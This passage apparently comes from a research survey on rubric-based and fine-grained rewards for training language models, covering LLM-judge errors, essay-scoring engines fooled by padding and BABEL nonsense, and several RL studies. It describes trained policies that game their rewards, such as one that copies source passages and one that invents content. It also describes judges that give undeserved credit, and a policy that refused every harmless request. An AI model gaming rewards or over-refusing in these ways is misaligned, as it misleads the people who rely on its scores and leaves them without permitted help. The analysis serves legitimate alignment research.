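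A criterion's wording may also influence a verdict more than the answer does. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts from only the text of a criterion, and the classifiers did better than chance. That alone isn't alarming, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, and a classifier could learn that answers are usually polite but seldom give a correct starting dose.

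In other experiments, Bagaria and colleagues tested the judge more directly. For each of 493 HealthBench criteria, a language model wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and another meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of the pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the verdict flipped in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

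These rates probably exaggerate the problem. The model that wrote the test material was small too, and may not always have produced the intended contrast, although the researchers checked its output. Reversing a criterion also doesn't always reverse the correct verdict. For example, an answer that never mentions an ambulance fails both "tells the user to call an ambulance" and "tells the user not to call an ambulance". The judge is much weaker than the best models of 2026. Still, developers could run the same test on their own judges, because a criterion that gets the same verdict whatever the answer contains adds nothing to a reward that compares answers to the same prompt.

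### When judges agree

Judges can agree closely when the rubric includes the correct answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, to grade answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2%. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same scores. By contrast, Sunkavalli's judges differed by up to 219 points on average on ENEM's 1,000-point scale, even though they all used the same rubric, and differences in their severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance.

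Much of this contrast is probably because two-thirds of Lin's questions had an official answer, which counted as part of the rubric, while the ENEM essays had none. Lin tested what each part of the rubric contributed by removing it on 12 questions. Agreement, measured by an intraclass correlation that equals 1 when judges are interchangeable, was .880 with the full rubric and .888 with only the official answer. With neither the criteria nor the answer, it fell to .628, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

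Lin attributes nearly all the benefit to the official answer. But for questions that had an official answer, no condition tested the criteria without it, so criteria that state the correct answer might work just as well. The ambulance criterion in the father's case does this, as do many criteria that a model writes from a reference answer. None of the guidance helped much with essays. Under every condition, the scores of the six sets of essays differed by at most 4% of full marks. The sets may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart.

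No humans graded Lin's answers, so high agreement does not prove that the scores were right. The judges gave every blank sheet a zero and the official answers an average of 99% of full marks, so they can recognize the extremes, but scores used as a reward must also separate the answers in between.

Lin also found no sign that judges give longer answers higher scores. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, but their average scores were almost equal, at 86.8% and 87.5% of full marks. However, if Sonnet's answers were worse, a bonus for length could have hidden the difference. Scoring the same answer with and without padding would be a cleaner test.

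Kucia and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B's overall scores on ASAP 2.0 correlated less with essay length than human scores did (.47 against .71). But on ELLIPSE, where the model scored separate traits, its scores correlated more with length than human scores did (.33 against .18). Scoring traits separately therefore does not guarantee that length matters less.

Features other than length can also sway a rater. Neither study varied an answer's confidence or polish while keeping its claims the same, so neither shows whether model judges share the crowdworkers' tendency to miss factual errors in assertive text. A developer could test this by rewriting an answer in a more confident tone and asking the judge about factuality again in a separate call.

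### Shared errors

Judges from different companies can also agree on the wrong verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch compared their three judges with Jev, a classifier-like model that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. From each of the seven datasets with graded scores, they took Jev's 12 most confident verdicts that disagreed with the human label. The other judges repeated Jev's error 96.0% of the time with per-criterion calls and 96.8% with whole-rubric calls.

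Judges will inevitably repeat some errors, especially if they are all strict. To estimate how many, the researchers counted how often each judge gave the same wrong score to other answers with the same criterion and human label. If errors were otherwise independent, the judges would have repeated about 50% of Jev's errors. Larger models from the same three companies repeated 94.8%. The result was similar for Perplexity's Decider, a second classifier-like model, where 86.5% of confident errors were repeated, compared with about 48% expected.

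Adding judges does little to correct shared errors. The median of the three judges' verdicts repeated Jev's error in 82 of the 84 cases, and a median of this kind was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. In Lin's study, average reliability was no higher with six judges than with two. Averaging over judges reduces $u$ but leaves $c$ unchanged, as it does with people.

Some of these errors may be reasonable verdicts on cases with doubtful labels. Rao and Callison-Burch had labels from several people for 72 of the 84 cases, and those people disagreed in 62 of the 72. The judges may also have lacked scoring conventions that the human raters knew. But the judges and Jev also agreed with one another more than with the human labels across all seven sets. On HelpSteer2, for example, their average quadratic weighted kappa was .66 with one another and .31 with the labels.

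To isolate judging errors, Mahmoud and colleagues have a stronger judge repeat the scoring. This method finds only errors that the stronger judge does not make. If both judges accept advice to see a doctor next week as meeting the ambulance criterion, their scores will match and the comparison will not reveal the error.

On six of the seven sets, Jev and the three judges scored answers lower on average than people did, but some answers could still have received undeserved credit. To detect cases where judges give the same undeserved credit, a developer needs labels from people who know the subject, or criteria that a program can check.

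## Gaming of scoring rubrics in schools and automated essay scoring

Students know their essays will be graded and often know the criteria, so education has the longest record of people trying to score well on published criteria. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, traces the idea of marking school compositions on separate qualities to a 1920 proposal by Burt, and says the main aim was to get markers to agree. Many university departments graded work as a whole until the mid-1990s, then moved steadily toward fixed criteria, which students often receive with the assignment. Sharing the criteria is fairer than leaving students to guess a teacher's tastes, but it also tells them what earns marks.

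### Writing to the rubric

*Writing to the Rubric* (Mabry, 1999) argues that even essay tests suffer from the effects of standardized testing. Standardizing essay scoring makes scores more reliable and schools easier to compare and rank. However, if every essay earns marks for the same features, teachers will teach those features and students will supply them, so the writing becomes standardized too. Essay tests still look harder to game than the multiple-choice writing exams that ASCD's *The Negative Impact of Testing Writing Skills* describes, in which students only look for errors in other people's sentences.

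Torrance (2007), in *Assessment as learning*, found something similar in post-secondary education and training, where explicit objectives, criteria and feedback can come to dominate learning. He calls the result criteria compliance, in which students learn to satisfy the criteria, with a lot of coaching and practice, instead of learning the subject. For example, a tutor might notice that a draft doesn't "evaluate two alternatives" and ask the student to add a paragraph that does. The next draft will score higher without any cheating, but the student may not understand the alternatives any better.

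### Why a list of criteria falls short

Sadler argues more generally that even if students didn't game the criteria and markers never made mistakes, many pieces of work would get a different grade under fixed criteria than under holistic grading. He limits the claim to work with no single right answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. It doesn't apply where the criteria cover everything that counts as quality, as they might for a problem-solving method that only has to be correct, efficient and able to handle hard cases.

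He calls the defect indeterminacy. For some pieces of work, the listed criteria and the rule for combining them cannot produce the right grade, however carefully the marker applies them. More information about the work doesn't help, because the system has no way to use it.

Any list of criteria is only a sample of the possible ones. Published lists for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler collected more than 50 from such lists and could have continued. Even a list of 12 therefore leaves out over three-quarters of the criteria he found. If an essay's main strength or weakness falls under a missing criterion, the marker has to ignore it or count it under one where it doesn't belong.

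A longer list wouldn't solve the problem. Experienced markers recognize some qualities they can't put into words, so those qualities can't go on a list. Other qualities exist only in combinations of criteria. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger groups, and a typical marking scheme gives no marks for any of them. The rows about easing the father's discomfort and calling an ambulance are one such pair.

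Sadler proposes a strict test for whether a list of criteria is sufficient. Nobody should be able to find, create or adapt a piece of work that is outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion, or one that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. Students can game a list that fails the second requirement. Failing only the first is unfair to some excellent students, but it doesn't give anyone a way to get marks for poor work.

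Ordinary marking tests the second requirement only on the essays students hand in. Training a policy is a much harder test, because it can make even rare counterexamples common.

### Markers who bend the rubric

Markers often don't use rubrics as intended. According to Sadler, they form an overall view of a piece of work while reading it and score the criteria afterwards. He quotes a 1963 account of beginners who chose a total based on their general impression, then divided it among the categories. Other markers score the criteria first, decide the total is wrong, and adjust the scores to reach the grade they think is right. Few will admit this to students or colleagues, because it looks like fudging.

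When markers adjust criterion scores to fit their overall impression, a reward model trained on those scores would in effect learn a holistic rating, with all its biases. This is worse than the ordinary halo effect because the adjustment is deliberate. But the same habit also limits gaming, because a marker can lower a few scores for an essay that meets every criterion but has no substance. A weighted sum doesn't allow for this judgment, so a rubric that seemed to work in a classroom may have depended on teachers overruling it.

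### The evidence for rubrics

*A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020) examined 93 passages of criticism from 27 publications and found that, with few exceptions, the evidence behind them was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Sadler is open to the same objection, since he developed his six observations about markers in conversations with academics and doesn't count how often each occurs. His argument that a short list is only a sample doesn't need such counts, but they would show how much it matters in practice.

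Panadero and Jonsson also complain that many critics assume rubrics are used only for high-stakes tests and other final grades. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics* concludes from their review that the remaining criticisms largely disappear if teachers use rubrics formatively, to help students improve work in progress. This defends rubrics well in classrooms but only weakly as rewards. Although a policy also improves through feedback, every test is high-stakes for it because it changes only in response to the score.

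A review by Jonsson and Svingby, quoted in *What Is a Rubric?*, found that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, topic-specific, and accompanied by examples or rater training. Reliability varies between criteria. *Toward the instructional utility of large-scale writing assessment* (Gearhart, Herman and colleagues, 1994) tested a rubric for children's stories and found that three of its six scales needed two raters to be reliable, while the other three needed as many as four. Agreement on totals can also be misleading. Sadler points out that many different combinations of scores add up to a middling total, so two markers can give the same grade while disagreeing on nearly every criterion.

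Some evidence suggests that rubrics help students learn. *Transparency in Assessment* (Jönsson and Prins) cites research in which explicit criteria improved performance and reduced anxiety. *The effects of instructional rubrics on learning to write* (Andrade) describes an experiment in which eighth-grade students wrote three essays, some with a rubric and some without. Those who had the rubrics scored higher on average on one of the three essays and could name more of the criteria. *Using rubrics for formative purposes*, a later review by Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025), found that the effects varied. In the successful interventions, teachers explained the rubric and how to use it, and students wrote something, received feedback or assessed themselves, and then revised.

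However, higher scores alone can't settle the dispute with Mabry and Torrance. A student who writes better and a student who merely complies will both score higher on a rubric that fails the second part of Sadler's test. Telling them apart would require comparing essays written with and without the criteria, judged without the rubric. Even if most students learned something, that would show only how students typically respond to a rubric, whereas optimization depends on the best available way to exploit it.

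### How a scoring engine grades an essay

Automated essay scoring has a longer record of deliberate attempts to exploit it. The first engine, Project Essay Grade, appeared in 1966. One of its best-documented successors is e-rater, which belongs to the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organization behind the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS research, describes how e-rater works.

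Human raters first score a sample of essays. The software then measures a set of features in each one, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce the human scores. For a new essay $x$, the engine calculates

$$\hat{s}(x) = b_0 + \sum_j b_j f_j(x),$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the value of feature $j$, $b_j$ is its weight and $b_0$ is a constant. In this version, e-rater had 11 features. Nine concerned the quality of the writing, including grammar, style, organization, development and the complexity of the vocabulary. The other two compared the essay's vocabulary with the words expected for that question.

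ETS researchers matched these features to six familiar classroom traits, such as ideas, organization and voice. The result looks like a rubric, but the engine resembles a reward model trained on holistic ratings, because its only aim is to predict the overall score. A feature's name also says little about what it measures. Suppose that a simplified engine uses the number of paragraphs, $n$, as a sign of organization and their average length in words, $L$, as a sign of development. If it takes the logarithm of each and weights them equally, their combined contribution is proportional to

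$$\log n + \log L = \log(nL),$$

which is the logarithm of the essay's total length. The engine now gives credit for length under two more respectable names.

Length is informative in honest exam essays because fluent writers write more in the time allowed. But the regression, like a reward model, doesn't show whether the human raters cared about length itself, and it gives length a fixed weight either way. A student who pads an essay therefore gets the same credit for length as one who develops an argument.

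On ordinary essays, e-rater measured writing ability reasonably well, though less well than a human rater. Wendler and Bridgeman include a study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students, each of whom wrote two GRE essays and supplied samples of coursework. Trained raters' scores for the coursework correlated at .38 with essay scores from two human raters, .31 with those from a single human rater, and .24 with those from e-rater.

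### Deliberate attempts to fool the engine

ETS also tested e-rater against deliberate attempts to mislead it. In *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), writing experts learned how e-rater scored essays, then tried to write some that would score higher or lower than they deserved. Two trained human readers scored the same essays. NCTE, the American association of English teachers, summarizes the results in a bibliography on machine scoring. The table compares them with those for the 1,700 students, showing how often two scores were within one point of each other on the GRE's six-point scale.

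| Essays | Two human raters | E-rater and a human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test essays | 99% | 93% |
| Essays written to mislead e-rater | 92% | 65% |

The human raters' agreement fell by 7 percentage points and e-rater's agreement with them by 28. The first row makes e-rater look somewhat better than it was, because it tended to give middling scores, which are seldom more than a point from any other score. ETS had also told the challengers what to aim at, an advantage few students have. They found it easier to inflate a score than to lower one, and repeating whole paragraphs was one trick that worked. Powers and colleagues conclude that e-rater may not evaluate essays accurately if it is the only scoring method in a high-stakes test.

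Les Perelman automated the gaming, as described in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*. With students, he built BABEL, a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words. Education Week (2014) reports that one such essay scored 5.4 out of 6, placing it in the 90th percentile. Perelman later tested 19 pairs of BABEL essays on e-rater, and their scores ranged from 4 for both essays to 6 for both. According to NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, he made these essays longer by generating two from the same keywords and shuffling their sentences together. E-rater didn't penalize the shuffling enough to matter, though it should have ruined any argument the originals had.

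Education Week quotes his conclusion that a machine which scores nonsense highly is not grading human communication. He is right that the engine doesn't measure meaning, but its scores can still predict how well ordinary people write, as the figures for the 1,700 students show. The prediction depends on a connection between long words and good writing, which BABEL breaks. As Goodhart's law suggests, an engine can be useful for measuring writing and still be a terrible target for writers.

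### Safeguards in operational scoring

The most effective safeguard is to have a person read the essay as well. In the GRE procedure that Wendler and Bridgeman describe, e-rater's score is only a check on the human score, although Perelman's *BABEL Generator* describes it as one of the two scores each essay receives. If e-rater's rounded score differs from the human score, another person reads the essay. Suppose that padded nonsense gets a 6 from e-rater and a 2 from a human rater. Averaging the two would give the candidate a 4. When e-rater's score is used only as a check, the 6 adds no points and leads only to a reading by a second person, who will probably also give the essay a 2.

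The rule can't catch an error that the person and the engine share. If both give a high score to a long, confident but empty essay, their scores match and no one reviews it again. This can happen because human scores can also correlate strongly with essay length, as they did in one of the collections used to test language-model graders. Still, the candidate now has to fool a person, so repeating paragraphs or shuffling sentences no longer works.

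ETS has also added detectors. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a short later account of the challenge, reports that newer versions of e-rater flag essays of the kind that had fooled it. In 2018, the ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor described a way to recognize BABEL essays. They describe such work as an iterative process in which developers evaluate each new gaming strategy as it comes to light and add a way to handle it. Their patent, *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2023), covers a classifier trained on generated nonsense and essays written in good faith.

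According to *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, this detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, because BABEL is a research tool that no student could run during the exam. Students could, however, learn to insert the same features by hand. A detector trained on BABEL's output might miss a padded essay by a real student, which would have some meaning and so resemble the good-faith examples more closely.

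Ordinary candidates surely rarely submit wholesale nonsense, but there is some evidence of a milder problem. A comparison in Wendler and Bridgeman of scores by gender, ethnicity and country found that e-rater and human raters gave almost identical average scores to most groups, but e-rater scored essays from mainland China much higher than people did. *A few more e-rater notes*, a post on the test-preparation blog TOEFL Resources, quotes Perelman as putting the gap on one of the two GRE tasks at over half a point, or 0.60 standard deviations. He adds that ETS researchers acknowledged coaching and gaming when they discussed the gap.

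Coaching is a plausible explanation for the gap, but the gap doesn't prove it. There was no similar gap for Taiwan, so the candidates' first language is unlikely to be the cause. ETS's follow-up work suggests that e-rater penalizes grammatical errors too little, overvalues long essays and occasionally undervalues content. A group that wrote long essays with many errors would therefore get inflated scores even without coaching.

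A language model that grades essays should be harder to fool with nonsense, because it can respond to what the sentences mean. That would block BABEL's method but not criteria compliance, where every paragraph makes sense and addresses a listed criterion. Good agreement with human graders on ordinary essays doesn't show that a model resists gaming, since e-rater also agreed well with them and could still be gamed.

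### From students to trained models

Keeping the criteria secret would protect an exam from gaming better than it would protect a reward. A student has to read the rubric or hear about it from a teacher, but a policy can learn what the rubric rewards from the scores alone.

A policy in training makes far more attempts than a student does. A student who wrote an essay in each of the 40 weeks of a school year, for twelve years, would produce 480. A training run that samples eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts produces 80,000 in a single pass. Coaching narrows the gap a little, because a tutor who sees many students' results can pass on whatever worked. Students also have reasons to write well besides the grade, and most would be embarrassed to hand in gibberish, whereas the reward gives a policy no comparable reason to avoid gaming the score.

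Length is also easier for a policy to add than for a student. In a timed exam, writing an extra page leaves a student less time to think, which is partly why length is correlated with ability. A policy can add a page without a similar tradeoff unless the developer penalizes length. A reward model that learned from human essays to score longer answers higher would rely on a correlation that no longer holds.

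BABEL's essays are probably unlike what a policy will produce, though. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages word salad, and a competent judge would mark it down. Neither obstacle applies to criteria compliance. The fluent answer about the father's muscle strain is much closer to the coursework that worried Torrance.

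## Training on fine-grained feedback and rubrics compared with holistic rewards

More accurate ratings don't always produce a better model, so researchers test finer feedback by training copies of one model on the same prompts, some with a holistic reward and some with a more detailed one. Comparing the copies can show which reward gives better answers on average. It can also show whether a reward is hard to exploit, but only if the evaluation doesn't repeat the reward's mistakes, because a policy that has learned to exploit a rubric will also score well on a test built like that rubric.

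### A reward for every sentence

Much of this research goes back to Fine-Grained RLHF, the method that Wu and colleagues built on span labels. Its three reward models score relevance by sub-sentence (a stretch of text ending at a comma or semicolon), factual accuracy by sentence and completeness by answer. The reward for the token at position $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

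Here $L_k$ is the number of segments that reward model $k$ scores, and $T_j^k$ is the position where segment $j$ ends. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The relevance and factuality models return +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for one with an error. The weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness, so a relevant but false sentence without commas receives a reward of $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$ as soon as it ends.

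A simpler experiment by Wu and colleagues isolates the effect of spreading the reward over the text. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using Perspective, an existing toxicity detector, as the only source of reward. The holistic version scored a finished text $y$ as $1 - P(y)$, where $P$ is its toxicity. The fine-grained version rewarded each sentence for how much it reduced the toxicity of the text so far. If $P_0$ is the toxicity before the first sentence, these rewards add up to

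$$\sum_j \big[P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - P(y_1,\dots,y_j)\big] = P_0 - P(y),$$

which differs from the holistic reward only by a constant. The fine-grained version still did better. The worst of four samples per prompt had an average toxicity of 0.081, against 0.130 for the holistic version, and toxicity fell in fewer training steps. Since both totals rank finished texts in the same order, the improvement probably came from showing the policy where the toxicity arose. A text that fooled the detector would earn the same total either way, so this kind of detail speeds up learning without making the reward harder to exploit. Perspective also supplied the evaluation scores, so the experiment couldn't have revealed such texts.

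The question-answering experiment compared a fine-grained policy, trained with all three reward models, with a policy trained on ordinary preferences. Both started from the same T5 model. The same workers supplied both kinds of feedback, and each kind took about six minutes per example. The workers then compared 200 pairs of answers. They judged the fine-grained policy's answer better overall in 30.5% of pairs, worse in 24.5%, and tied in 45%. If each policy were equally likely to win when there was no tie, a split at least as uneven as this one, 61 wins to 49, would occur about three times in ten.

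The differences on particular errors were larger. The fine-grained policy made fewer factual and relevance errors, and its answer was more complete in 19.5% of pairs and less complete in 9.5%. But the workers looked for the same categories of error they had labelled for training. Only the overall comparison could have caught a fault outside those categories, and it showed at most a small advantage for the fine-grained policy. Even so, the preference-trained policy did not win the overall comparison, although it had trained on overall preferences.

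Wu and colleagues also compare the accuracy of the reward models. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the preference model picked the answer that workers preferred only 57.2% of the time. They see this as confirmation that a narrow question is less ambiguous than an overall one, but the two tests were different. The researchers built the completeness pairs from labels on missing information, so one answer in each pair had been marked as leaving out less. The preference pairs came from overall choices among four answers by the same model, each of which could have a different mix of faults. Guessing gives 50% on both tests, but the highest achievable accuracy is lower where workers disagree more. The relevance and factuality models had accuracies of 69.6% and 77.8%, but they classified single segments, so those figures aren't comparable either.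 Even a fair comparison would show only that completeness is easier to predict than overall preference, and a property that is easy to predict, such as word count, isn't necessarily a good reward.

### Removing one of the rewards

Wu and colleagues also trained policies with one of the three reward models removed. Answers averaged about 102 words with all three and about 179 words without the relevance reward. Without that reward, the policy copied long stretches of the source passages supplied with each question. Its completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74, but its answers overlapped less with human-written ones.

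The formula shows why copying pays. If a sentence has probability $p$ of passing the factuality model, it adds an average of

$$0.5p - 0.5(1-p) = p - 0.5$$

to the factuality part of the reward, so any sentence with a better than even chance of passing is worth adding. A sentence copied accurately from the source should usually pass, which makes it worth up to 0.5, and it may raise the completeness score too. The relevance reward counters this. If the copied sentence consists of two irrelevant sub-sentences, it loses $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ and is no longer worth adding on factual grounds alone.

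Removing the factuality reward produced the opposite fault. Answers shrank to about 78 words and their relevance score rose from 0.52 to 0.72, but the policy stopped using the passages and made up much of its content. In each case, one of the two remaining reward models gave much higher scores to worse answers. Each criterion worked only because another counterbalanced it. A developer who mistakenly left relevance out of a rubric would get the same copied answers, and they would score very high on completeness.

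Small changes in the weights also affected the answers. When Wu and colleagues raised the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4, answers shortened from about 110 to 75 words, and the share of sentences that passed the factuality model fell from 86% to 76%. Developers can therefore customize the policy by adjusting the weights, but a poorly chosen weight can reduce accuracy.

### Rules for safe behaviour

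*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) divided the general goals of being helpful, correct and harmless into detailed rules for Sparrow, DeepMind's dialogue model. People labelled violations, and a separate reward model learned to predict them. Sparrow correctly cited evidence for its answers to factual questions 78% of the time, and it broke the rules 8% of the time when people tried to make it misbehave. The 8% measures the finished model's resistance to such attempts and doesn't show whether the policy could learn to break a rule without the raters noticing.

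*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a method in which a language model checks the rules. One reason for the method was that some annotators, when ranking replies about self-harm overall, had favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries. This judge model estimates the probability that each of a set of short statements about a reply is true, such as that it contains an apology or criticizes the user. A linear formula turns these probabilities into a reward, which is added to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. The table gives the results of human evaluation in per cent.

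| Training signal | Replies with no unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings added | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With rule-based reward added | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. The rule-based policy beat the one trained on human safety ratings because it refused fewer harmless requests, though it was slightly less safe. Part of this difference may come from faults in the human data. After the first training run on those data, the policy refused every harmless request in the test because the comparisons contained too few refusals ranked low. The researchers had to repair the data before using them as a baseline.

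The rule-based policy leads the policy with no safety training by only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so the difference could be due to chance. But on a separate set of unsafe requests from real users, an independent safety classifier passed 95.2% of the rule-based policy's replies and 85.7% of the other policy's.

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their main automated evaluation reuses the statements from the reward, so its errors may match errors in training. They therefore added human evaluators, who did not know which model had written each reply. These evaluators were members of the research team who knew the safety policy well, so they could catch the judge's mistakes in applying it but were less likely to notice faults in the policy itself.

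### The same judge with and without a rubric

Experiments from 2025 allow a closer comparison, because the same judge supplies both the rubric reward and the holistic one. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, in separate runs on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 16 answers to each prompt. They tested two ways of using the rubric. In the explicit mode, the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of those verdicts. In the implicit mode, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The main baseline is a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

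The implicit mode beat this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench's medical conversations and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so the 31% gain is much less than 31 percentage points. The model that wrote the rubrics had also seen a reference answer to each question, an advantage the baseline lacked. A smaller experiment on 1,000 HealthBench prompts separates the effect of the rubrics from that of the reference answers. The table gives the trained policies' scores in per cent.

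| What the judge scored with | No reference answer | Reference answer available |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| Rubric, implicit mode | 32.0 | 35.9 |

The judge saw the reference answer in the top right cell, while only the rubric writer saw it in the bottom right cell. The rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. Giving the judge a good answer to compare with is therefore enough to gain about two-thirds of the difference between the weakest and strongest conditions.

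Every policy in the table was trained on one overall score per answer. The experiment therefore supports showing a rubric to a judge that gives a holistic rating, but it doesn't show that separate verdicts are better. Gunjal and colleagues found that the implicit mode performed best overall and warned that fixed weighted sums can be brittle, so how the verdicts are combined may explain some of the difference.

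In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the judge does score each item separately. The method has five steps.

1. Several small models answer each of 130,000 real user instructions, with varying success.
2. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads these attempts and writes a checklist of ways to fail, with a weight from 0 to 100 for each item.
3. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model to be trained, writes two answers to each instruction.
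4. The larger model scores both answers on every item 25 times, and the scores are averaged. Where a program can check the item, its verdict is averaged with the judge's score.
5. The 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item become training data, with the answer that has the higher weighted average as the preferred one.

One baseline used the same judge with a nearly identical prompt and the same 25 samples, but no checklist. Another used Skywork, a highly ranked reward model that gives each answer one score. Higher numbers are better throughout the table.

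| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | Same judge, no checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (format rules) | 75.0 | 75.8 | 73.0 | 77.3 |
| InFoBench (listed requirements) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (overall comparison) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (overall comparison) | 33.5 | 44.8 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

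With the same judge, the checklist did better on all five benchmarks, while training without a checklist made the model slightly worse. This is the best evidence here that separate questions produce a better training signal than a holistic score. The programs contributed only part of the gain, since without them the checklist policy still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, 3.5 points above the policy trained by the same judge without a checklist.

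A judge without a checklist can fail to tell good responses from bad ones. In one example, a user asked for a short greeting in Spanish, and the judge gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave the translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. The program, which checked only whether the text was in Spanish, passed both.

### Choosing the criteria

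Splitting the judgment into criteria helps little if the criteria are generic. Gunjal and colleagues tried judging every answer by the same fixed rubric, which covered correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness, and it did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The checklist study had a similar baseline, in which the judge rated instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty separately and the reward was the average. The model trained on that reward scored 71.5 on the IFEval measure in the table, below the untrained model's 75.0. Both methods use separate criteria, but the judge still has to work out what a correct or helpful answer to the particular question would contain.

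How developers find the criteria also matters. When the larger model wrote checklists from the instruction alone, without seeing failed attempts, the trained model's score on FollowBench fell from 75.3 to 72.8. InFoBench scores were almost the same either way. This fits Dawes's argument that choosing which factors to look at matters more than finely adjusting how much weight each one gets. Studying failures is one way to choose those factors.

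The model that writes the rubric doesn't need to be especially capable, though. On HealthBench, policies trained with rubrics that o3-mini wrote without a reference answer scored 32.4%, and those trained with rubrics by the much weaker Qwen-7B-Instruct scored 31.9%. Both scores are well above the 23.9% from training with the judge and no rubric. A 7-billion-parameter model probably adds little medical knowledge to GPT-4o-mini's, so some of the benefit must come from spelling out the requirements.

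Gunjal and colleagues also removed parts of the rubric. A policy trained on the full rubric scored 37.2%, and one trained only on the essential criteria scored 34.9%. Removing the "pitfall" criteria left the score at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. They report no error margins for these runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

Absence-based criteria may still be useful, because this experiment can't show how well-written criteria against false claims or padding would perform. Pitfalls are meant to catch common errors, but the rubric-writing model was instructed to begin each one with either "Does not mention" or "Recommends". In a sample rubric about treating acidosis, the only pitfall is failing to mention the risk of correcting it too quickly. An answer avoids that penalty by mentioning the risk, so the pitfall is a presence-based criterion with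 its sign reversed. Gunjal and colleagues also suspect that their generated pitfalls were too vague to penalize bad answers effectively.

### Tests that resemble the reward

Each policy did best on the benchmarks that resembled its training reward. The checklist policy won on the three that count how many explicit requirements an answer meets, and the Skywork policy won on the two where a judge picks the better answer overall. On AlpacaEval, the Skywork policy led by 8.6 points, but by only 4.4 after a correction for length, so longer answers account for part of the lead. On Arena-Hard, its lead grew from 0.5 to 1.9 points after a correction for style. An evaluation that tested only explicit requirements would have favored checklists over the reward model on every benchmark.

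HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics. Physicians wrote its criteria, so it is a more independent test than the training rubrics, but a policy that has learned to mention many relevant points will do well on any rubric that lists many of them. GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice and gives credit only for the right option, whatever else the answer includes, so the gain of up to 7% suggests that rubric training improved more than coverage. However, a multiple-choice test can't detect padding or false reassurance.

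A more serious doubt is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards in the medical experiments and scored the final policies on HealthBench. An answer that earned undeserved credit in training would probably earn it again in the test. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) measured how easily this judge gives such credit. They took 1,000 answers that judges had credited with meeting a criterion and had a stronger model delete everything that met it, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time. When they deleted only general statements, it gave credit 93.1% of the time, so deleting the required content instead lowered the rate by only 11 percentage points.

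In one of their cases, the rubric requires the policy to ask where a patient lives. The policy states only that guidelines vary by region, and the judge marks the criterion as met. The 82.0% figure may not apply exactly to Gunjal and colleagues' results, because the judge had different instructions and the implicit mode gives no separate verdicts. But it makes a HealthBench score from GPT-4o-mini weak evidence that a policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores gives better medical advice.

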